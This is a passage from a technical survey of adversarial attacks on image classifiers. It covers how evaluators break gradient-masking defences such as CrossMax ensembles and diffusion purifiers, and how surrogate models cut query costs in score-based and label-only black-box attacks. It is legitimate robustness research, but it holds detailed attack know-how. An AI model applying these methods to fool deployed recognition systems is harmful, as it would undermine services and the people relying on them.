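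With the mean in place of CrossMax, PGD can optimise the scores of all the layers together. A perturbation that makes most layers score "dog" above "cat" also fools CrossMax, so attacking the copy can lead to a perturbation that works on the full defence. However, the attack has to continue past its first success on the copy. The mean already picks "dog" in the table, so an attack that stopped there would return an image that CrossMax still classifies as a cat. If PGD continued until "dog" had gained slightly more than one further point on "cat" in every layer, both the early and late layers would score "dog" higher, and CrossMax would pick it too.

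### What the re-evaluation found

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had made the same replacement to test for gradient masking. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, robust accuracy was 57.8% with CrossMax and 39.1% when a mean replaced its last step. A plain mean without the subtractions gave 40.6%. They argued that accuracy would have dropped further if CrossMax had been masking gradients. But the 39.1% was measured by attacking the mean version, which is a different model, and adversarial training and random noise could keep that model's accuracy well above zero whether or not CrossMax masked gradients. A sharper test is to try the perturbations that fool the mean version on the CrossMax version.

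Zhang and colleagues used this method in an evaluation first released as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They plotted the loss around an image and attributed its irregularity to the defence's randomness and the way it combines layers. They then built up an attack from standard parts. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and come from the corrected version of the paper, because perturbations in the first version exceeded the budget.

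| Attack | Robust accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD on the full defence | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| With transfer from the copy that uses a mean | 32.6% | 21.4 |
| With averaging over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 5.1 |
| With further changes to the attack | 11.3% | 16.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the complete attack lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 14%. The human-like appearance of the perturbations was therefore no guarantee of robustness.

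Replacing CrossMax accounts for half of the 42.7-point drop in accuracy between plain PGD and the final attack. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images and repeated each measurement ten times. Repeating the measurements reduces the noise from the defence's randomness, but not from the choice of images. With 100 images, that choice alone gives an accuracy near 30% a standard error of four to five points. This is too small to explain the 21-point drop from replacing CrossMax, but the 5-point drop from averaging is less certain.

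Replacing CrossMax with averaging gives a better gradient for the search on the copy, and the resulting gain is purely a transfer result. The APGD runs with a shrinking budget also searched only on the copy. The corrected paper includes results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, so the evidence against the defence comes from more than one group's attack.

The last step in the table is harder to classify because it combines several changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the first version's code as a loop of up to 20 PGD rounds, each starting from the image the previous round produced. That loop reuses perturbations as starting points, but Fort does not say which model supplied the gradients in the later rounds, and the corrected attack may differ.

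The ablation (the step-by-step comparison in the table) therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a warm start. Measuring it would require two searches of equal length on the full defence, one starting from the copy's perturbation and one from the original image. The ablation also doesn't show how much each change in the final step contributed to the 16.2 points. The order of the changes matters too, since averaging might have helped more or less if Zhang and colleagues had added it before the transfer.

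The ablation also does not show how much of the masking comes from CrossMax and how much from the rest of the defence. *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, a small public experiment by the GitHub user KellerJordan, shows that CrossMax can mask gradients by itself. KellerJordan tested CrossMax on ten separately trained models, without the layer predictions. PGD on the CrossMax ensemble left its accuracy at 77.8%, but PGD on the standard ensemble of the same ten models produced images on which CrossMax scored 2.2%.

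The same experiment shows that attacking CrossMax directly with PGD produced perturbations that were weak against both CrossMax and the standard ensemble. Those images left the standard ensemble at 78.4% accuracy, whereas PGD run directly on that ensemble reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

### Fort's reply

Fort accepts that adaptive attacks can fool the defence but disputes how often. He points out that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook. His own attacks within the budget, on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, left accuracy on CIFAR-100 above 20%, a figure he calls preliminary. Both the model and the attack differ from those behind the 14% figure, so either could explain the gap. Fort's figure is also only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, because stronger attacks could lower it.

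His other objection is that some attacks counted as successes may change what the image depicts, in which case the model has made no mistake. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong label as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. This is a fair challenge to the usual assumption that perturbations within ε = 8/255 don't change what an image depicts, especially for images only 32 pixels wide. But two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how many of the successful attacks the objection applies to.

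### How much of the defence to remove

The mean copy follows one of two recommendations from Tramèr and colleagues more closely than the other. The first is to attack a function as close as possible to the full defence, including any pre-processing. The second is to find the one or two components whose failure would break the whole defence, and target only those. Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke illustrate both.

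In Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the layers' predictions are the important targets, because an attacker who changes enough of them also defeats CrossMax, the rule that combines them. Removing CrossMax makes those predictions easier to attack with gradients, but it also changes the function, so a perturbation can fool the copy without fooling the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add complexity to an attack only when a simpler one fails. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would first attack the full defence directly, then remove only what is necessary to get a usable gradient. Zhang and colleagues' copy changes the combining rule but keeps the random versions of the image and every layer's prediction.

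A warm start could ease the conflict. The search on the copy would cover the region where the full defence gives poor gradients, and a search on the full defence would then start from the result and correct for the missing component. This works only if the full defence has a usable gradient near the copy's perturbation. It does in the three-layer example, where the perturbation fools the mean but not CrossMax, and the CrossMax gradient correctly points to the early layer, where dog is one point short. With 54 layers and fresh noise on every run, the gradient might be much less useful at that stage.

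### A front end that barely changes the image

Removing a component changes the defence little when the component barely alters the image. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) studied such a component in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a denoising network in front of a trained image classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very small learning rate. The front end had no rounding, randomness or other operation known to break gradients. It also had a shortcut that adds the input to the output, which designers normally use to help gradients flow.

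Ordinary PGD, with 50 steps and five restarts, still left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 88% accuracy, compared with 91% under no attack. Without the front end, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The protected models' accuracy stayed above zero even when the budget allowed any change to any pixel. An attacker could then replace the entire image, so the attack must have failed to find adversarial images that existed.

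Boytsov and colleagues got around the front end by leaving it out. Since its output is close to its input, they ran APGD on the classifier alone and passed the resulting images through the complete model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that had itself undergone adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, the results at an attack budget of 8/255 were:

| Attack | One model | Random choice among three models |
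|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by a query-only attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The query-only attack succeeds against the single model, which shows that the model masks its gradients. When the defence chooses among three models at random, the scores vary from query to query, so the query-only attack no longer reveals the masking. The transfer attack still works because its search uses no gradients or scores from the defended model.

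Boytsov and colleagues also report a version of BPDA that cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with the front end to 0%, from 88% under ordinary PGD. Their version takes the gradient from the classifier at the current image, without passing that image through the front end. The front end therefore does not affect the direction of any step, and the method is closer to attacking the copy than its name suggests.

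Transfer did not always reduce accuracy to zero. When the classifier was adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, transfer left 43.6% accuracy, compared with 82.6% after the gradient attacks. Much of the 43.6% probably comes from the classifier's own robustness, which leaving out the front end does not reduce.

### Purifiers and copies that are too easy

Diffusion purification adds noise to the incoming image before classification, then uses a generative model to remove the noise in a series of small steps, which is intended to remove the adversarial perturbation as well. Computing a gradient back through all those steps can take more memory than an attacker has. The attacker can use a shortened or simplified purifier instead, but some of these substitutes produce attacks that are far too weak.

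*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several substitutes, keeping the same ResNet-50 classifier throughout and varying only the purifier in front of it. The substitutes included a filter that averages each 5 × 5 patch of pixels, a Gaussian blur with a little noise, and a diffusion purifier (DDIM) cut to three denoising steps. The attacker ran PGD for 40 steps within a budget of 4/255, averaging over the purifier's randomness, and then submitted the image to the other purifiers without further search. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong behind each of the five diffusion purifiers.

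| Target purifier | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Through the averaging filter | Through the Gaussian filter | Through three-step DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 54.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 91.2 |

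Leaving out the purifier, which had worked for Boytsov and colleagues, achieved almost nothing against four of the five. DiffPure's error rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.0%. Using the filters as substitutes worked little better against those four, even though the attack fooled each filter on every image when aimed at it. The filters were too easy to fool, because a perturbation could get past an averaging filter without any of the properties it needed to get past a diffusion model.

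Three-step DDIM is also a simplification, but it keeps the operation that the perturbation must withstand. Perturbations made on it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across all targets, including the simple filters, JPEG compression and the bare classifier. They succeeded against the averaging filter 94.2% of the time and the Gaussian filter 96.2%. Perturbations made for the harder purifier worked on the easier ones, but the reverse mostly failed.

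Wang and colleagues explain this asymmetry by mapping where each purifier's output still responds to small changes in the input. Weak purifiers respond almost everywhere, so an attack on one can rely on pixels that a stronger purifier will smooth over. Stronger purifiers respond in fewer places, so an attack on one has to concentrate on those places, which tend to overlap between purifiers.

Standard BPDA's approximation for purifiers fails for a related reason. When computing the gradient, it assumes the purifier returns the image unchanged. This is roughly true of a light filter, but a diffusion purifier visibly alters even clean images. BPDA with averaging raised DiffPure's error rate to only 15.8%.

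Averaging mattered more here than it appeared to in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. An earlier method, DiffPGD, also attacks through DDIM but doesn't average over the purifier's randomness. Its success rate across all the targets was 66.0%, compared with 80.4% for the attack that averages. The comparison held the surrogate, the budget and the number of steps fixed, so it isolates the effect of averaging better than a sequence of cumulative changes can.

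The shared classifier makes these attacks easier than they would be against an unknown system, since the attacker had full access to everything behind the purifier. An evaluator testing their own defence has that access anyway. Wang and colleagues ruled out any search on the target because they wanted to know whether an attack that breaks one purifier also works on others. An evaluator who can compute even a rough gradient through DiffPure could search from the DDIM perturbation for successful attacks on the 36.4% of images that DiffPure still classified correctly after transfer.

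## Starting a query-limited attack from a local model's perturbation

An attacker who can only query the target cannot delete the component that hides its gradients, so the surrogate has to be a local model, a separate model that the attacker runs on their own computer.

If the target returns scores, the usual gradient estimate averages over N random directions uᵢ, each tried with a small step σ:

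$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

This takes N + 1 queries per step. NES, an attack named after natural evolution strategies, uses this kind of estimate in PGD. AutoZOOM needs as few as two queries per step and can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to search in fewer dimensions. An earlier attack, ZOO, measures the slope for one pixel value at a time and needs over two million queries for an average ImageNet image, according to Suya and colleagues. NES and AutoZOOM need far fewer, but still take tens of thousands of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet model.

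### The hybrid attack

Suya and colleagues combined these searches with transfer. Their hybrid attack handles each image as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD on the summed losses of several local models, and keep the result as a candidate.
2. Submit the candidate to the target. If it already has the label the attacker wants, stop. The cost is one query.
3. Otherwise, run NES or AutoZOOM on the target from the candidate, staying within the ε-ball around the original image, until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.
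4. Add the images from that search, with the labels the target gave them, to the local models' training data, and retrain the local models from time to time.

Suya and colleagues based their attack on three hypotheses. The first was that a local adversarial example is a better starting point than the original image, even if it fails to transfer. This clearly held for normally trained targets, but the gains on adversarially trained targets were mostly small when the local models were normally trained. The second was that retraining the local models on the target's outputs would improve them, which happened on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The third was that local gradients would help steer the search on the target. They found no evidence for this and left gradient steering out of the attack.

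The experiments tested the starting points without any retraining, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 target was a DenseNet with 93.1% accuracy, and the local models were three much simpler LeNets. The ImageNet target was another DenseNet, with ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 as the local models. All the attacks were targeted, aiming for the class that the model considered least likely. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for searches from the original image, and the figure after it is for the hybrid attack.

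| Dataset and search | Candidates that transferred | Success rate | Queries per success, all images | Queries per success, images that did not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 | 3,248 → 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 77.5% → 89.2% | 3,284 → 1,000 | 8,254 → 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 | 2,143 → 781 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% → 99.8% | 1,091 → 340 | 1,632 → 934 |
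| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 45,166 → 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% → 100% | 18,797 → 14,430 | 19,030 → 14,939 |

Each average is the total number of queries, including those spent on failed searches, divided by the number of successes, so some MNIST averages exceed the limit of 4,000 queries per image. The paper gives the ImageNet limit as 10,000, but NES averaged 18,797 there with no failures, so the real limit must have been higher. The paper also reports a saving of at least a third for every normally trained target, but its ImageNet figures give savings of 32% for AutoZOOM and 23% for NES.

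### Separating transfer from the better start

The hybrid attack saves queries in two ways: some candidates succeed immediately, and the remaining searches start from a better place. The MNIST results for AutoZOOM show how much each contributes. An attacker who checked every candidate for transfer, but started the remaining searches from the original image, would pay about

$$0.628\times 1+0.372\times 3{,}248\approx 1{,}209$$

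queries per success, down from 1,610. Starting those searches from the failed candidates replaces 3,248 with 770 and brings the average down to about 287. The reported figure is 282, because 1.1% of the images never yielded a success and the average has to be weighted accordingly: (0.628 + 0.361 × 770)/0.989 ≈ 282.

The figure of 1,209 needs a larger correction. Searches from the original image failed on 8.7% of all images, and the published averages don't show how many of those images had candidates that transferred. If none did, the figure falls to about 1,015. Skipping the transferring images therefore accounts for 30% to 45% of the total saving, and the warm start accounts for the other 55% to 70%.

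On ImageNet, nearly all of the query saving came from the warm start. Every NES attack succeeded, so its averages need no correction. Skipping the search on images whose local candidates already transfer lowers the NES average only from 18,797 to 18,383 queries. Starting from the local candidates on the remaining images lowers it to 14,430, which accounts for about 90% of the saving. Only 3.4% of the local candidates transferred, but starting from the ones that failed still saved about a fifth of the queries.

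The images that did not transfer were harder than average to attack. Starting from the original image, AutoZOOM needed 3,248 queries per success on them, twice the average for all MNIST images. The totals imply that the images that did transfer needed only about 420 to 870 queries each. An image close to the boundary of the wanted class, or with a large region of adversarial examples nearby, is easy to attack on almost any model, so its candidate is likely to transfer and a search on the target would also have been short. Checking for transfer therefore leaves the harder images.

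Comparing averages over different sets of images can hide the benefit of a warm start. With NES on MNIST, warm-started searches took 3,376 queries per success on the difficult images, while cold searches took 8,254 on the same images. Cold searches averaged 3,284 over all images, and comparing the warm-started searches with that figure would make the warm start look useless.

The number of queries needed also varied widely among the images that did not transfer. On ImageNet, the easiest tenth took 1,522 queries each with NES, against an average of 14,828 over all the images. An attacker who needs only a few successes can save queries by ranking the images by the target's loss at each failed candidate, which is already known from the transfer check. Suya and colleagues report that choosing images in a good order saved over 70% of the queries when the attacker wanted ten successes from 100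 ImageNet images. The loss at the start is a useful guide to which images will need few queries, though it can mislead an attacker choosing between two starts for one image.

### Good starting points from nearly orthogonal gradients

To test whether local gradients could steer the search, Suya and colleagues attacked the local models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, saved the intermediate images, and compared the local and target gradients at each one. The gradients were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Earlier work had found the same on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues suggest that gradients of deep networks are noisy and change sharply with small changes to the image.

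Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, provide evidence for this explanation from single models. They moved images along a model's own gradient towards an adversarial example and recomputed the gradient on the way. After a fifth of the distance, it was nearly perpendicular to its original direction. If one model's gradient can turn that far over a short distance, near-orthogonal gradients in two models are weak evidence about whether their class boundaries lie in similar places.

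A small cosine can also be more useful than it seems. If an attacker measures the slope along N random perpendicular directions in an image with d values, the best estimate has an average squared cosine of N/d with the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with cosine α is therefore as informative as about α²d random directions. At α = 0.05, that is about 8 directions on CIFAR-10 and 670 on a 299 × 299 ImageNet image. The same cosine could be of little use on small images but save hundreds of queries per step on large ones. This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues, working on ImageNet, did benefit from surrogate gradients.

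Suya and colleagues noted that Cheng and colleagues had tested only untargeted attacks, and left open whether surrogate gradients could help with targeted ones. Tashiro and colleagues later showed that they can. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a limit of 10,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Targeted attacks succeeded on 25.0% of images with random directions, 65.3% with Cheng and colleagues' method, and 92.0% with Tashiro and colleagues' method, which uses the surrogate to compute output-diversified search directions. It also needed fewer than half as many queries on average as Cheng and colleagues' method (985 against 2,123). Its directions vary from one query to the next, whereas Cheng and colleagues tilt every direction towards the same surrogate gradient. The two ResNets are closely related, but a VGG-19 surrogate gave similar results.

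A surrogate gradient can also set the order of a search. *GreedyPixel* (2025) changes one pixel at a time and uses a surrogate to decide which pixels to try first. It reports fewer queries on average than with a random order.

Trying a surrogate's finished perturbation first can take fewer queries than using surrogate gradients throughout the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared three attacks in Tashiro and colleagues' setting, with the same four surrogates available to each. The Square Attack, a random search that ignores surrogates, averaged 2,317 queries, and Tashiro and colleagues' method averaged 1,242. Submitting surrogate perturbations first and running the Square Attack only on the failures averaged 117. Most of that drop probably comes from transfer. If each failure took the usual 2,317 queries, a transfer rate of about 95% would produce the same average even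 if the starting point didn't speed up the search.

### When the target returns only a label

Many services return only the top label, without scores. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave that label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of the wanted class or random noise, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. They measure progress by the remaining distance to the original, usually the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), and succeed when that distance falls below a threshold.

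If the target still classifies a transfer candidate correctly, the attack cannot start from it, but the attacker can still use its direction. The attacker can continue along the line from the original image through the candidate until the label changes, then use binary search to find the boundary.

The Boundary Attack, an early method of this kind, alternates between a random sideways step, which keeps the distance from the original constant, and a small step towards the original. It can need hundreds of thousands of queries. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, biased the sideways steps in three ways. They drew smooth noise patterns instead of independent pixel noise, concentrated changes where the current image differs most from the original, and tilted each step η towards a surrogate gradient η_S:

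$$\eta_{\text{biased}}=(1-w)\,\eta+w\,\eta_S$$

Before mixing the two, they remove the part of the gradient that points towards or away from the original image. They recommend a w of at most 0.5, so that a poor surrogate slows the search without stopping it.

On ImageNet, the surrogate bias added little. Within 15,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 33% of images without any bias and 38% with the surrogate bias. With smooth noise and regional masks, it reached 80% without the surrogate and 85% with it, but at 10,000 queries the surrogate version was slightly behind, at 69% against 72%. The surrogate was weak, with PGD transfer from it succeeding on only 9% of images. Surrogate gradients helped more in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attacks had 1,000 queries per image. Smooth noise reduced the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients reduced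 it to 9.5.

Tashiro and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement by drawing all the Boundary Attack's random steps from four surrogates. This reduced the median distance after 10,000 queries in targeted ImageNet attacks from 27.05 to 3.76.

Park and colleagues designed their 2024 attack, SQBA, for budgets of 1,000 queries or fewer. It starts in the direction of the sign of a surrogate's gradient and uses binary search to reach the boundary. It then follows surrogate gradients computed at several points between the original and adversarial images, choosing whichever brings the adversarial image closest to the original. When progress stalls, it switches to gradients estimated from the target's labels. On an ImageNet VGG-16, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack without a surrogate,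 reached 2.2% and 40.8%. SQBA's lead shrank from 63 points to 40, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the start and the first few surrogate steps.

### Searching for the shortest ray

More recent attacks treat the problem as a search for the best direction. For a direction θ from the original image x, they define the distance to the nearest misclassified image along that ray:

$$g(\theta)=\inf\{\lambda>0:\; x+\lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|\ \text{is misclassified}\}$$

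The attack adjusts the direction θ to minimize g, the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along θ. Computing g takes a binary search with several queries, but a single query can show whether a slightly different direction is better. The attacker submits the image at the current distance along the new direction, and if the target misclassifies it, the boundary in that direction is no farther away.

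Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, add surrogate gradients to this search. Their simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses one query per direction, random or surrogate, to get the sign of the slope. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, they calculate that a surrogate gradient improves the estimate once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.014. This is roughly the average absolute cosine for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, so the surrogate only has to do better than a typical random direction. Above about 0.61, the surrogate makes the estimate worse, because the method uses only signs and so gives an excellent direction no more weight than each random one. Their other method, Prior-OPT, uses extra queries to measure how steep the slope is along the surrogate's direction and weights that direction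 accordingly.

Ma and colleagues also tested starting untargeted attacks from either the best of 100 random directions or the direction of a PGD perturbation from the surrogate. The search and surrogate stayed the same, so the comparison directly tests the effect of a warm start. The table gives the mean ℓ₂ distance on ImageNet, with the random start before each arrow and the PGD start after it.

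| Target and search | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, Prior-Sign-OPT | 42.4 → 15.3 | 5.8 → 4.9 |
| Inception-v4, Prior-OPT | 18.1 → 12.2 | 4.0 → 4.5 |
| Vision Transformer, Prior-Sign-OPT | 28.0 → 18.4 | 4.9 → 4.3 |
| Vision Transformer, Prior-OPT | 22.7 → 17.8 | 5.2 → 5.0 |

The warm start helped in all four cases at 2,000 queries, but by 10,000 the gap was small, and in one case the random start was ahead. Prior-OPT gained less from the warm start than Prior-Sign-OPT, probably because it already makes better use of the surrogate at every step.

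An attack can also improve on a random start without a surrogate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that their starting direction, which requires no queries, aligns better with the sign of the true gradient than random starts do. They report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries.

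Among untargeted attacks that use a surrogate, PARS-OPT has the strongest published results. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares it with 13 earlier methods. PARS-OPT adds momentum to Prior-OPT and estimates the gradient at a point ahead of the current direction. ARS-OPT is the same search without a surrogate. The table again gives mean ℓ₂ distances on ImageNet.

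| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 1 | 28.4 | 14.2 | 29.4 | 14.1 |
| SQBA | 1 | 19.0 | 7.4 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT, low-resolution directions | 0 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 14.0 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
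| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Surrogates help most when queries are scarce. Drawing random directions from a 56 × 56-pixel space needs no surrogate, yet by 10,000 queries it gives almost the same distance as PARS-OPT with one surrogate on Inception-v4 and a shorter distance on the Swin Transformer. The choice of surrogate also matters. Against the Swin Transformer, PARS-OPT with only a ResNet-50 as its surrogate had a larger distance than SQBA at 2,000 queries. Adding ConViT, a transformer like the target, more than halved PARS-OPT's distance.

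In targeted attacks, the advantage of a surrogate was smaller and sometimes disappeared. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT with low-resolution directions reduced the distance to 7.4, while the best version with a surrogate reduced it to 7.8. On the Swin Transformer, the version without a surrogate did better at every budget from 2,000 queries up. Ma and colleagues identify a difficulty specific to targeted attacks. A direction that leads to the wanted class on the target model may lead to a different class on the surrogate. Their method must then choose another class on the surrogate to compute a gradient, so the surrogate may guide the search towards the boundary of a class the attacker does not want.

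## Why a weak or mismatched surrogate gives a poor start

Suya and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a hybrid attack, which submits each surrogate perturbation to the target and searches from the ones that fail. Starting from perturbations found on three normally trained surrogates saved almost no queries. They then repeated the attack with two adversarially trained surrogates, keeping the same target, 1,000 images and limit of 4,000 queries per image. All the attacks were untargeted.

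| | Normally trained surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that transferred | 10.1% | 40.7% |
| Query saving per success, AutoZOOM | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Query saving per success, NES | 0.7% | 32.1% |
| Success rate, AutoZOOM (64.3% from a cold start) | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Success rate, NES (38.1% from a cold start) | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Warm start better than the original image, AutoZOOM | 73.1% | 95.5% |
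| Warm start better than the original image, NES | 85.0% | 97.1% |

The query savings come both from perturbations that transfer directly and from better starts on the remaining images. For the normally trained surrogates, the paper also reports the average number of queries per success on only the images whose perturbations did not transfer. With the surrogate starts, this average fell from 3,117 to 2,997 for AutoZOOM and rose from 9,932 to 9,977 for NES, so the starts themselves helped very little.

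There is no such breakdown for the adversarially trained surrogates, and direct transfer alone could account for the entire reduction in queries they gave AutoZOOM. Cold AutoZOOM searches failed on 357 of the 1,000 images. Each failure used 4,000 queries, and together the failures used about 84% of the total, so the average number of queries per image depends mostly on how many images fail. The better surrogates cut the failures to 313, but the 44 extra successes could all have been direct transfers.

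The last two rows of the table are better evidence about starts. The wins in these rows must include draws, because 31% of the AutoZOOM searches failed even with the better surrogates, and a failed search cannot have used fewer queries than a search from a cold start. The share of images where the warm start was worse is easier to interpret. If no image whose perturbation transferred counts as worse, AutoZOOM did worse from the warm start on 30% of the remaining images with normally trained surrogates and on 8% with adversarially trained ones.

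The opposite mismatch did less damage. In targeted attacks on a normally trained target, switching to the adversarially trained surrogates cut the transfer rate from 63.6% to 18.4%, AutoZOOM's saving from 77.1% to 35.7%, and NES's saving from 68.9% to 31.2%. A saving of about a third is still useful, and it is larger than the 18.4% of images that transferred. Unless those images were much harder than average, many of the candidates that failed to transfer must also have been good starts. Similarly, perturbations made for a hard diffusion purifier worked on easy ones, while those made for an easy purifier mostly failed on hard ones.

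### Mixed ensembles

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target was normally or adversarially trained might combine both kinds of surrogate. Suya and colleagues measured the transfer rates of all 31 combinations of their five surrogates and found none that did well on both targets. On a separate set of images, the three normally trained surrogates had transfer rates of 65.6% to the normally trained target and 9.4% to the adversarially trained one. The two adversarially trained surrogates had rates of 18.1% and 37.8%. Combining all five gave rates of 63.5% and 9.5%, almost the same as the three normally trained surrogates alone.

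The likely reason is that the attack maximises the sum of the surrogates' losses. A small change to the image raises a normally trained model's loss much more than a robust model's, so the gradient of the sum comes mostly from the normal models. The sum can become very large while the robust models still classify the image correctly. Suya and colleagues suggested focusing the attack on the robust models but did not test this. An attacker could do so by giving the robust models' losses more weight or by maximising the smallest loss in the ensemble.

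Combining surrogates of the right kind did help. The best single normally trained surrogate had a transfer rate of 53% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on MNIST, compared with over 63% and 60% for the ensembles. Using an ensemble instead of a single surrogate also reduced the average number of queries by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on MNIST.

Adding models to an ensemble helps little if they all make the same mistakes. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) therefore compares the gradients of candidate object detectors and builds an ensemble from the detectors whose gradients are least similar. This needs no access to the target, but it ensures only that the surrogates differ from one another. A diverse set of normally trained models may still be a poor match for an adversarially trained target.

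### Retraining surrogates during the attack

Suya and colleagues retrained the surrogates on the target model's outputs after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. The table shows figures for fixed surrogates before each arrow and for retrained surrogates after it.

| Target and search | Queries per success | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normally trained, AutoZOOM | 282 → 194 | 60.6% → 74.7% |
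| MNIST, normally trained, NES | 1,000 → 671 | 60.6% → 76.9% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, AutoZOOM | 49,776 → 42,755 | 3.4% → 5.1% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, NES | 69,275 → 51,429 | 3.4% → 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained, AutoZOOM | 276 → 459 | 65.6% → 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained, NES | 340 → 427 | 65.6% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, AutoZOOM | 2,532 → 2,564 | 9.4% → 10.1% |
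| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, NES | 7,317 → 7,303 | 9.4% → 10.7% |

On MNIST, retraining also made the surrogates harder to fool. With NES, the share of images on which PGD fooled all the surrogates fell from 96.6% to 25.2%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the new training images for CIFAR-10 were too similar, since each search produces many slight variations of one photograph. The training set also began with only the 1,000 images under attack, which is very few for CIFAR-10. Suya and colleagues propose mixing in ordinary images or leaving some surrogates unchanged.

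On CIFAR-10, the starts remained useful even as the transfer rate fell. After retraining, only 19.7% of candidates transferred to the normally trained target, yet AutoZOOM needed 459 queries per success, 62% fewer than the 1,203 it needed from a cold start. Some of that saving came from early images, which the attack processed before retraining had done much harm.

Later attacks also learn from the target's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes two, LeBA and Simulator, that update the surrogate continuously. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) repeatedly trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs, including its output on the image under attack, and then attacks that surrogate. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns a distribution of perturbations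 on surrogates, transfers only some of the distribution's parameters and fits the rest with queries to the target.

Copying the whole target model is rarely worthwhile for a small number of attacks. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. At 1,203 queries per success, that many queries would be enough for about 3,300 successful cold-started attacks.

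### Features that the target does not use

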